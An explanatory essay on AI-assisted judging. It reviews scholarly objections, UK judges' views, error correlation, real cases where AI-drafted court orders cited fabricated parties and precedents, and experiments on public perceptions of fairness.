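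Volokh suggested starting with arbitration, where both sides consent. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, then approve an AI arbitrator that reached those results. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) already advertise an AI arbitrator in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*. They say it performs as well as a human and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They built the product, so a joint test like the one Volokh describes would be better evidence.

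Passing every test may not be enough. In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) separates problems such as bias and secrecy, which people can at least imagine solving, from the question of whether machine-produced text can be law in the full sense. A patient who recovers after surgery has little reason to care whether a robot operated, but a woman contesting a fine in court expects someone to listen to her, weigh what she says and take responsibility for the decision. Avery draws here on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who describes law as a system in which people answer to one another.

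Avery leaves the question open, allowing that a ruling's authority might require only signatures, votes and public reasons, whoever wrote the first draft. A judge who hears the woman, decides, and then has a model write up the decision still gives her most of what she came for. Avery's example is therefore a much better argument against automated decisions than against AI-assisted drafting.

### People who could stand in the dock

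*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, those who judge others must be subject to judgment themselves. A juror who votes to convict knows that a jury could one day try her. On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be put on trial.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) hold that this objection would apply even if machines became better than people by every practical measure. They add that trading places in this way makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. They would not count a model's recommendation of a shorter sentence as mercy.

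In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that the ideal serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve by different means. If the point is to restrain cruelty, for example, legal limits on punishment and an appeal to a human court might also do that. This is a good reply, but it does not help if people value judgment by an equal for its own sake, as many do when the state seeks to imprison someone.

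In ordinary civil cases, judges also meet the ideal of being open to judgment themselves more in form than in practice. Someone could sue Tom's judge over an unpaid loan, but her salary makes it unlikely that she will ever be in Tom's position. AI-assisted drafting also satisfies the ideal too easily, since a judge who signs a draft without reading it is just as open to being judged as one who studies the file.

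### A drift toward standard treatment

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) focuses more on how using machines to judge would affect everyone's idea of justice than on whether a machine may judge. It distinguishes equitable justice, in which a judge makes a discretionary moral judgment about an individual case, from codified justice, which applies standard procedures to a set of facts. American law already has plenty of codified justice, including sentencing guidelines and tables for awarding disability benefits.

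AI makes codified justice cheaper, so courts will use more of it. As people get used to it, they may see discretion as expensive and arbitrary, which would make it easier for courts to adopt more AI. The law could then change to suit the software. For instance, some definitions of murder require a "malignant heart", and lawmakers might replace that with something easier to measure.

A piece in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, uses video review in soccer to illustrate the problem. Video generally settles whether the ball crossed the line, but the referee uses it only as advice on penalties and ejections, which depend partly on what a player deserves. Many people want the same division of labor in court. Re and Solow-Niederman discuss that option, along with cautious experiments and attempts to program discretion into the software. They find a larger government role in shaping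 the market for these systems most promising.

Treating cases more uniformly can also be an improvement. In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a study by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, one UK judge thought that human involvement in sentencing minor offenses was mostly "negative", because it let each judge's preferences affect the result. In 2019, Re and Solow-Niederman expected AI to favor whatever courts could turn into data. Current language models have removed part of that problem because they can read documents such as a letter of apology.

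With AI-assisted drafting, the drift would probably come from the judge's workload, because the draft already contains a standard paragraph and writing an exception for an unusual defendant takes half an hour. Courts could detect this by comparing how often judges depart from the usual result before and after adopting the tool.

### Slow courts and second-class courts

A court that people cannot afford or that takes years to decide a case has a legitimacy problem too. In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter (2022) reports that many people hope AI will finally provide the access to a court that human rights treaties promise. Winter compares AI with real judges rather than ideal ones, and suggests that there may even be an obligation to adopt AI that discriminates less than real judges do. But Winter also warns that moving power from judges to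 advanced AI could threaten judicial independence, and does not see how to prevent this.

Courts may adopt AI drafting out of need before the debate over whether they should is settled. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, tells American trial lawyers that overburdened courts will probably find AI drafting irresistible. Morrison (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, describes the same overload but urges American courts to be slow to replace judges, because machines may not be able to meet constitutional requirements.

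Small claims are the obvious place to start letting AI decide cases. One of the UK judges said that people bring about 1.5 million small money claims a year, most never reach a judge, and AI could resolve many of them. Opponents can answer that only people with large claims would then get a human judge. The sum at stake is a poor guide to how much a case matters, since €4,000 may matter more to Tom than €4 million does to a bank.

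Even a second-class court is better than no decision at all. But many small claims are debts that the defendant never disputes in court, and these already end in a quick order for the creditor. The Stanford study of California default judgments showed that courts can miss serious defects in such claims. AI that looks for these defects would give absent defendants some of the protection they now lack, while AI that only issues the orders faster would mainly help the companies that sue.

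A court could let either side choose a human judge instead of the AI, at no extra cost and without a much longer wait. If companies with good lawyers still often chose the AI, it would be hard to call the AI system a court for the poor.

### Judges already sign other people's words

Supporters of AI drafting often compare the model to a law clerk. The comparison has some merit, because clerks in many American courts do much more than polish the judge's prose. Volokh describes judges who give a rough outline to a staff attorney (an experienced court lawyer) and receive an opinion to edit. Staff attorneys also write memos that recommend a result before the judge has read the parties' briefs. In the federal appeals court for the western states, they present simple cases to a panel of judges with a draft decision. Anyone who thinks a judge should never start from a proposed outcome must object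 to these practices too.

The comparison with law clerks is a weak defense of AI drafting in courts where judges write their own judgments. A justice of the UK Supreme Court told Solovey and colleagues that nobody else would write any part of the justice's judgments. An assistant might prepare a chronology, but the justice would still consult the documents when writing.

American trial judges also sign findings and orders drafted by the winning side's lawyers. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticized judges who copy such findings word for word, but treated the findings as the trial court's own. The trial judge in that case had already announced the result and the main reasons, and the losing side had a chance to respond to the draft. Everyone also knew who had written it and whose interests the writer served. An AI draft normally stays inside the court, so Tom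 can't object that the draft omits his text message until it has become a judgment.

| | Law clerk | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the text | The judge who signs it | The judge who signs it |
| Training | Learns the judge's standards by working with her | Learns from its developer, then follows her instructions |
| Confidentiality | A personal duty, with a job and a career at risk | Depends on the supplier, unless the court runs the model itself |
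| Conversation | Explains the draft and may object without being asked | Explains the draft, but perhaps not what produced it |
| Scale | One judge or one court | Possibly every court in the country |
| Errors | Vary from clerk to clerk | The same error can appear everywhere |

A judge is as fully responsible for a decision drafted by AI as for one drafted by a clerk. Clerks, like AI models, don't answer to the public, and a judge cannot excuse a wrong judgment by blaming one. But clerks have a conscience and a reputation, which give them reasons to be careful before the judge sees anything. Because a model has no such reasons, the judge has to supply that caution herself.

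A judge who works with a clerk learns which mistakes the clerk tends to make, and the clerk learns to judge. UK judges worried that junior judges who have AI write model answers will never acquire the skills to criticize them. Volokh noticed the same problem in law firms. If AI replaces all the junior lawyers, there may be nobody left some decades later who can edit its work. A court can reduce this danger by continuing to hire clerks and having them write some drafts without AI, but it would lose part of the saving from using AI.

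Good clerks also notice what the judge forgot to ask. Schlegel, in *The Tool Followed My Instructions*, describes an AI tool that answered only the questions it was given, while an experienced clerk "can see the question behind the question". If Maria's judge asks only whether a vague message can prove payment, a clerk might ask whether anyone has checked Tom's bank statement for a withdrawal that evening. A court could instruct a model to look for missing questions, but Schlegel does not want a tool that invents issues or acts as if it knew better than the judge. Giving software the freedom that makes a clerk useful would be worrying because thousands of judges would share the same software.

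The biggest difference between an AI model and law clerks is probably that a model can repeat the same error in every case. Suppose 10,000 debt cases a year depend on the same exception to a time limit. If a different clerk drafts each one and 2% of clerks misread the exception, about 200 drafts will be wrong. If one model drafts them all and has a 2% chance of misreading it, the average is also 200, but there is a 98% chance that none will be wrong and a 2% chance that all 10,000 will be.

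These numbers are invented, and the model's errors would rarely be so uniform, but shared errors are a real danger because they are harder to notice. When clerks disagree, courts issue conflicting judgments, which alert lawyers and appeal judges. If every court makes the same mistake, it can look like settled law. A shared error is easier to repair once found, because the court can correct the model and search for every affected case. To find those cases, it has to know which judgments the model helped write.

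### Simulated judgments

In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues use the term "simulated judgments" for an arrangement in which a language model goes beyond legal research and office work and contributes to a judicial opinion, while a human judge keeps ultimate control over the reasoning and remains responsible for the decision. They ask which technical, epistemic, procedural and legitimacy concerns set real limits on this arrangement and which could be resolved by better oversight, institutions and rules.

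Technical problems such as fabricated citations look the easiest to solve, because courts can check the sources. Procedural problems may be solvable too. Tom cannot answer a draft he has never seen, for example, but courts could let both sides correct the model's summary first, as the American Arbitration Association does.

Epistemic concerns are about what the judge knows. They are harder to resolve because a court cannot give the judge control over the reasoning. She has it only if she knows enough about the case to notice when the draft is wrong. Part of the legitimacy concern also depends on this knowledge, because without it the simulated judgment is in practice an automated decision that the judge has signed.

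### What twelve UK judges would not hand over

Solovey and colleagues held three one-hour focus groups in 2025. The participants were five justices of the UK Supreme Court, one judge of the Court of Appeal, five of the High Court and one of the County Court, which handles most ordinary civil claims in England and Wales.

Participants thought a human should make the final evaluation of a case. One said that if logic leads to a result that looks wrong, "something's gone badly wrong", and that a judge's job is to notice this and find a humane answer. Participants also expected a human to decide whether to send someone to prison or take children from their parents. One judge suggested that having a human decide such cases might become a matter of human rights, even if AI would decide better. This is close to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's position.

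Judges' views on using AI for the facts depended on the court. A County Court judge called finding the facts "the main part of our job" and thought it belonged to humans. Another judge called setting out the facts on appeal, where the lower court has already found them, "extremely tedious" and would gladly leave it to AI. The distinction between finding facts and restating them is sensible, and it is a reason not to start with AI drafts in the lowest courts, where the facts are most often in dispute. But those courts also have the largest caseloads, and participants thought drafting help would be most useful there.

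Supreme Court justices also valued their discussions with one another. "We can't have a room of robots doing that," one said. Another participant observed that five judges are more likely to be right than one. That advantage would shrink if all five prepared with the same model, because they might all bring its mistakes to the discussion.

Other tasks seemed suitable for AI, including deciding extensions of time, where a mistake can be reversed, and writing versions of judgments for children. One participant said AI could save 10% of the judge's time by summarizing the paperwork and suggesting "what the right answer is". Suggesting an answer before the judge has formed a view is hard to reconcile with keeping the evaluation human. Another participant could imagine AI resolving a £500 dispute over a used car.

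Twelve judges are too few to represent the profession, and 11 of these sat in the High Court or above. County Court judges with hundreds of small claims might set different limits on AI. Some participants expected these limits to change as people get used to AI decisions in the rest of their lives.

### What a signature has to mean

One participant said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name" and therefore have to check all of it. Any judge who signs a decision is responsible for it, but the judge really takes that responsibility only by checking all of it.

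In 2023, Colin Birss, a judge of the English Court of Appeal, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and put the answer in a judgment. According to Avery, Birss said that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same paragraph. He could therefore vouch for it as fully as if he had typed it. Most drafts are harder to vouch for because they contain facts and choices that the judge did not have in mind beforehand.

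For those drafts, a judge should be able to explain the decision without the text in front of her. Maria's judge should know that Tom sent a message the next morning, what he said it meant and why she was not convinced. She can do this only if she has read the message and listened to Tom, since a summary might have left out the message or his explanation. She needs to have accepted the reasons and be willing to apply them to the next debtor, even if she didn't choose every word.

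The judge must also have been free to reject the AI's draft. A judge who has ten minutes for a case, or whose supervisor gets an alert when she departs from the recommendation, has much less control than her signature suggests. Brazilian judges have less than an hour per final ruling on average. If courts set such a pace, the people who set the targets and chose the tool share responsibility for the errors that judges miss.

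Appearances matter too, but they can conflict with honesty. In February 2026, a federal appeals court reviewed a Texas election case that Judge Xavier Rodriguez had decided. The court noted that he had described in an interview how he used AI, though it was not certain that the interview concerned this case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the court's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and that the public must not think judges outsource their work. The first part of the warning is right, but the second could teach judges to keep quiet about using AI, since Rodriguez attracted the comment by speaking openly.

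A judge's signature on an AI-drafted decision is easier to trust if someone can check that she decided the case herself. The court should therefore keep the draft and a record of what the judge decided before she saw it. If the court cannot give judges enough time to know their cases, it should call the results automated decisions and follow the stricter rules that many legal systems have for those.

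## What happens when an AI-assisted ruling is challenged

A party who suspects that a judge signed a model's draft without really deciding the case can usually do little except appeal. Appeal courts look for wrong results and unfair procedure, and a judge's use of AI does not necessarily involve either. In most successful challenges so far, the problem was visible in the ruling itself, for example because it cited a case that does not exist.

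### What an appeal can correct

Suppose Tom appeals against the order to pay €4,000. If the judge wrote that a message naming no sum can never prove payment, the higher court can decide for itself whether that is the law. It will be more reluctant to overturn her findings of fact. In American federal courts, an appeal court may overturn a trial judge's finding only if it is clearly erroneous. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, the case about findings drafted by the winning side, the US Supreme Court said that a choice between two reasonable views of the evidence cannot be clear error. A reasonable judge could read the message either way, so Tom would probably lose this part of his appeal. Some European appeal courts re-examine the facts more freely. Tom could also complain of unfair procedure if the court had ignored his main argument, as happened in the Spanish eviction case.

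Appeal courts defer to trial judges on the facts partly because trial judges hear the witnesses. That justification fails if the judge took a finding from a model that was given only the written record. An appeal court will rarely know that this happened, but if it did, it would have good reason to re-examine the evidence.

Bad reasons alone are not enough to overturn a ruling. Appeal courts "review judgments, not opinions", according to a 2024 decision described on the legal blog 600 Camp, so a winner cannot appeal just to get a better opinion. A loser usually has to show that the error could have changed the result. If a model invents two precedents but the order is still correct, the order will often stand.

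### What the losing side has to know

Before litigants can challenge a judge's use of AI, they have to find out about it. The judge will rarely disclose it in the judgment, and an appeal court normally considers only the record of the case, meaning the filings, evidence and orders. Litigants also have little time, since a party to a civil case in American federal courts usually has 30 days to appeal a final judgment.

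Even judges can guess wrong about whether another judge used AI. In its ruling on a Texas election case, an appeals court suggested that Judge Xavier Rodriguez had used it. The article the court relied on did not support that suggestion, according to Zeller's *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*. Zeller writes for a company blog, but the court itself had expressed doubt.

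John LaPaglia lost a consumer claim against the games company Valve in private arbitration. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had left the decision to AI. According to his petition in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the arbitrator had told the lawyers about using ChatGPT to write an article, was in a hurry to finish before a trip, and stated facts in the award that nobody had put in evidence. LaPaglia's side also showed ChatGPT a passage and asked whether AI had written it, and it answered yes. That answer is nearly worthless as evidence because chatbots cannot reliably recognize machine-written text. The unsupported facts are a better argument, since they would be a problem no matter who wrote them.

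### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

The most serious American case began in June 2025, when teachers, students, parents and organizations challenged a Mississippi law on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) that, among other things, bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training. On July 20, federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law until the court can consider it more fully.

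According to a later opinion by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. The court said the order also claimed without evidence that three universities had already cancelled DEI programs because of the law. It quoted four phrases, such as "critical race theory", that do not appear in the law, and relied on statements from four people who "may not even exist". Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, and Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reported the opinion.

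The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court removed the order and replaced it with a corrected version, backdated to July 20. The state then asked the court to make both versions public. On August 1 Wingate refused and attributed the problems to "clerical errors", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

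Wingate (2025) gave a fuller explanation in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked about AI. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket", the court's public list of filings and orders. He said that someone then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks, and that he removed it so that nobody would cite it. He explained that he had used "clerical" to mean that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft.

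This explanation does not account for the corrected version, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, an appeals court decision that does not exist. Either nobody checked that version properly or the check failed. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation that same month. Printing every cited case would have exposed the nonexistent decision, but not the 11 false plaintiffs. If the clerk used Perplexity only as Wingate describes, the false plaintiffs were introduced while it was summarizing the case, a task often thought to be one of AI's safer uses.

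Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues, and the state appealed. Vance and Bose (2026) report in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* that the state also asked for a new judge, partly because of the AI-assisted order. At the hearing, one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not influenced the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

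On October 22, 2026, the panel set the injunction aside and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the proceedings were "a botch job" and accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of ignoring and manipulating the law. The Fifth Circuit rarely takes a case away from a judge. It has two tests for doing so and found that this case met both. One is whether an outside observer could reasonably doubt the judge's impartiality.

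The invented parties, however, were in the July order, and the appeal was about the later injunction. The panel also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. The case therefore does not establish that fabricated material alone is enough to overturn a ruling.

The panel did not sanction Wingate or decide whether the law is constitutional. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contains the order. The blocked parts of the law can now take effect (Bates, 2026, *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal*). The plaintiffs can ask the full appeals court to rehear the case. Otherwise they must persuade a new judge to protect them, although they had no part in the errors.

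### An opinion withdrawn without an appeal

In New Jersey, federal judge Julien Neals withdrew a faulty opinion himself. On June 30, 2025, he refused to dismiss a lawsuit that shareholders had brought against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyer sent him a list of errors. As Grassley (2025) summarizes it, the opinion attributed to the defendants statements they denied making, attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of several cited cases. The lawyer did not mention AI, and according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, he did not ask Neals to reconsider. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

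Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, which both his chambers and the law school prohibited, and that his chambers had released an early draft by mistake. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that in late August he issued a corrected opinion, which again refused to dismiss the case. A footnote in the corrected opinion says that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but does not mention AI.

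Neals believes the quick withdrawal avoided any irreparable harm. Withdrawing the ruling was faster than an appeal, which federal law usually does not allow at that stage. But the unchanged result is weak evidence that the errors did not matter, because a judge who has already announced a result may find it hard to reconsider. If Grassley had not written to both judges, the parties in these two cases might never have received a full explanation.

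### Invented cases in Georgia and Quebec

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court relied on two nonexistent cases that seem to have come from a lawyer. Nimat Shahid's husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified her by publishing a notice, which the law allows if a spouse cannot be found after a diligent search. She had moved to Texas after they separated. The court granted the divorce in July 2022. In October 2023 she asked it to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that relied on the two cases. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both earlier and appears to have written the order for the judge.

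Lynch then defended the order on appeal with 15 citations, 11 of which were invented or irrelevant. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals made no finding about "who (or what)" put the fake cases in the order, because it corrects only errors of law and cannot take new evidence. It could decide the appeal without that finding. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, so the court would normally have presumed that the trial court had followed the law. But it held that the fake cases overcame this presumption and made meaningful review impossible. It set the order aside, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed.

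This reasoning would help other litigants, because Shahid did not have to prove that anyone had used AI or that she would have won under the real precedents. The judge still signed an order without discovering that the only two cases it cited were fake. Another Georgia judge's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) now requires lawyers to certify their citations in draft orders as well as in briefs.

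In April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award that arbitrator Michel Jeanniot had made in August 2025 in a dispute between a care home and a Montreal health authority. Every link to a precedent in the award led to a different case, according to The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*. Sheehan relied on the principle that "he who decides must hear". Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision, as Sookman (2026) explains in *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*.

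Commentators disagree about how far the ruling goes. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) attributes the annulment to the use of AI in writing the reasons. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* reads the ruling more narrowly, as an objection to relying on authorities that do not exist. The narrower reading is more plausible, since a court would probably also have annulled the award if an arbitrator had invented the same cases without AI. But the fake cases also suggested that Jeanniot had not done the legal work himself, which is why the judge was concerned about delegation.

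Blake also reports that the court thought AI's logic was too rigid for decisions that require discretion. That is an odd description of language models, which can answer the same legal question differently when asked twice. Quebec's courts have since barred their own judges from using generative AI for any part of judging (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026).

### A conviction annulled and a ruling upheld

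In 2025, a judge in Esquel, in Argentine Patagonia, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained a line, evidently left over from a chatbot's answer, that introduced a section as re-edited and "ready to copy and paste". That October, the appeal court, which had found no invented cases, annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before another judge because it could not tell whether the reasoning was the first judge's own.

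The leftover line could also be there because the judge wrote the section himself and asked the chatbot only to tidy it up. A record of his prompts could have shown this and perhaps saved the conviction.

Colombia's Constitutional Court let an AI-assisted ruling stand in judgment T-323 of 2024. A mother had sued a health insurer over the cost of her autistic son's treatment. In January 2023 a judge ruled in the boy's favor. His ruling included several of his questions to ChatGPT and its answers, including one on whether an autistic child is exempt from certain fees. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he turned to ChatGPT. It also told the judiciary's governing body to write guidelines.

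The judge had printed the chatbot's answers, so anyone could compare them with Colombian law. It is harder to know whether he made up his mind before reading them, because a judgment may give the legal reasons first even if the judge started with the chatbot's answers.

### The tests behind these rulings

These courts did not apply a common standard, but three considerations recur: whether the judge decided the case before using AI, whether the error affected the result, and whether the judge disclosed the AI use.

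| Case | Decided before using AI? | Did errors affect the result? | AI use disclosed? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Unclear | Unclear, but the panel also found legal errors | After a senator asked | Injunction set aside, new judge |
| New Jersey | Unclear | Same result after correction | After a senator asked | Judge withdrew and rewrote the opinion |
| Georgia | Unclear, since a lawyer apparently wrote the order | Court could not tell | No | New hearing, lawyer fined |
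| Quebec | Court found improper delegation | Court treated the fake cases as undermining the process | Court inferred it from the award | Award annulled |
| Argentina | Court could not tell | Court could not tell | By accident | New trial, new judge |
| Colombia | Yes, according to the court | No | In the ruling | Ruling stands |

A reviewing court can reasonably ask whether the judge reached a decision before seeing the AI's draft, but the judge is usually the only witness. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the algorithmic risk score. A dated note of the judge's provisional decision would be better evidence than a later recollection.

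An appeal court can test the effect of an invented precedent fairly well by ignoring it and checking whether real law supports the order. This test does not work when the judge had to weigh evidence. If a draft dismissed Tom's message and the judge adopted it, nobody can know what she would have decided without the draft. A new hearing, as in Georgia, is then a better remedy, though Maria would wait longer for her money.

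Disclosing AI use makes mistakes in a ruling easier to find, though it does not fix them. Courts could encourage disclosure by treating disclosed use as routine when the judge has checked the text, and by ordering a new hearing more readily when she has concealed it.

All these tests depend on someone noticing a problem. None of the rulings in the table was set aside because a fluent draft had left out the losing party's best evidence, and such an omission would be much harder to detect than an invented citation. As models invent fewer cases, there will be fewer successful challenges over invented citations, even if judges do not review drafts any more carefully.

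### When both courts use the same model

An appeal protects litigants partly because a second court may notice what the first one missed. Suppose each court misses 10% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, the second court misses 10% of the errors that got past the first, so 1% survive. If both courts miss exactly the same errors, 10% survive and the appeal has corrected nothing. More generally, the share that survives is

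*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the share that each court misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, 5.5% of errors survive, more than five times as many as with independent courts.

The 10% is invented, but the misses could easily become correlated. If a model leaves Tom's message out of its summary for the trial judge, it may well do so again when the appeal court asks it to summarize the same file. Tom's lawyer might also use that model to look for grounds of appeal. If the two courts share a search tool, both could overlook the precedent that would have helped him.

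A shared model could still be worthwhile if it were good enough. If each court using it missed only 1% of errors, only 1% would survive even if both courts missed the same ones. The same share would survive review by two independent courts that each miss 10%.

The calculation also assumes that every error reaches the appeal court. About 2% of judgments in Pakistan are appealed, so if losers appealed wrong judgments no more often than correct ones, the appeal court would see only about two of every 100 wrong judgments. Losers with a good case probably appeal more often than that, but even a fully independent appeal court cannot make up for judges who review drafts carelessly before signing them.

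Appeal judges can keep some of their independence by reading the evidence on the decisive point before any AI summary. Using a different model may also help, but to do so the appeal court must know which model the trial court used.

### Should courts keep and disclose prompts and drafts?

Missing records caused much of the uncertainty in these cases. The Fifth Circuit wrote that it was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had attached the original Mississippi order to a later motion, because Wingate had removed it from public view. Wingate wrote in his letter that the clerk's office would keep a copy, and Neals wrote the same in his about his withdrawn opinion. Neither letter mentions keeping the prompts, which would show what the clerk and the intern asked for.

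The main objection to disclosing prompts and drafts is that judges need to deliberate in private, where they can try out ideas that they later reject. American courts generally do not let a party question a judge about how she reached a decision, and litigants do not normally see a law clerk's memos. If Maria's judge knew that lawyers would read her prompts, she might not ask a model for Tom's strongest arguments, since the request could look like bias. She might also switch to a private chatbot account, which would leave the court with no record.

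This is a good reason not to publish the records routinely, but a weak reason not to keep them. A court could save prompts, sources and drafts automatically and seal them. An appeal court could open the file if the judgment contained a concrete sign of error, such as an invented case, a fact that is not in the evidence or leftover chatbot text. To find errors that leave no such sign, judges from another court could examine a random sample of files under the same duty of confidentiality.

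The parties should see some material before the judgment. They are normally entitled to respond to the evidence a court relies on, so if an AI search tool adds a fact from the internet, Tom and Maria should both see it. They should also be able to correct a model's summary, as in the American Arbitration Association's system. Neither step reveals what the judge thinks of the case.

Courts would also have to keep these records for longer than 30 days, the usual time for appealing a federal civil judgment. If courts had deleted them at that point, the records would have been gone more than two months before either American judge explained what had happened.

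## Whether the public sees AI-assisted judging as fair

Most people who lose in court never appeal, so courts rely on them to accept the judgment and comply with it. Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair. In experiments, participants usually rate a decision as less fair when a machine makes it than when a human judge does, a difference researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. Having a human judge review the machine's recommendation can close the gap, even if the review is minimal.

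### John Smith's day in court

Research on the gap largely starts with Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In September 2020, they asked 1,710 Americans to read one of three stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses his case in all three. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, a bank teller dies of a heart attack while he robs her, and he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

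In each version of the experiment, either a human or an algorithm decided John's case, and the text described both as highly competent. John had a hearing in only some versions. If the algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision process was either easy enough to follow that John could work out how much each factor had counted, or too complex to describe simply. The experiment did not test the effect of a statement of reasons, which is different from an easy-to-follow process.

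Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, giving human judges an average of about 4.4 and algorithms just under 4. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the differences between these figures could easily be due to chance. The type of case mattered more than who decided it, since participants rated the refund procedure more than a point below the sentencing procedure whether a human or an algorithm was deciding. Small claims may be a safe place to try AI judges for other reasons, but this experiment offers little evidence that the public would object to them much less there.

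A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story and found a gap of 0.58 points. The published results imply these average ratings:

| | No hearing | Hearing | Hard to follow | Easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

A hearing and an easy process each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, with no clear difference in the size of the increase between human judges and algorithms. Human judges were therefore still rated higher when both followed the same procedure. But participants considered an algorithm with both improvements roughly as fair as a human judge with neither. This could matter for people who now get no hearing, but it would not help much in Maria's case, because Tom already has a hearing before a human judge.

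Chen and colleagues also estimate that doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explain 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness 27%. The belief that an algorithm understands John less well explains 12%, and the belief that he had less of a say only 2%. If these estimates are right, the gap may shrink as people see AI become more accurate. But they depend on a strong assumption that the researchers could not test. It could fail if, for example, people who simply dislike the idea of a robot judge give it low marks for both accuracy and fairness.

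### Adding a human reviewer

Few courts propose to let an algorithm decide alone, so the follow-up is more relevant to AI-assisted drafting. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. This time the decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation. In a seminar summary of the study, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Hermstrüwer (2026) reports that some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one, and that even the brief review closed the gap.

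The researchers warn that this allows "human-washing", in which token human oversight can win acceptance for a flawed automated process. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 drafts, a court whose judges catch 20% of serious errors issues four times as many wrong judgments as one whose judges catch 80%. If people respond only to the judge's presence, they may consider both courts equally fair. A court that wants public approval would then have no reason to pay for the more careful review.

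Human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. A court that looks only at average approval could miss this difference.

A different experiment suggests that judges still lose a little support when they use AI. For *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans, about a third each Black, Hispanic and White. The participants read about a judge who decided on bail or a sentence using expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both.

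| | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI tool | AI tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Fairness of procedure (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Words chosen for the story (higher is more positive) | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

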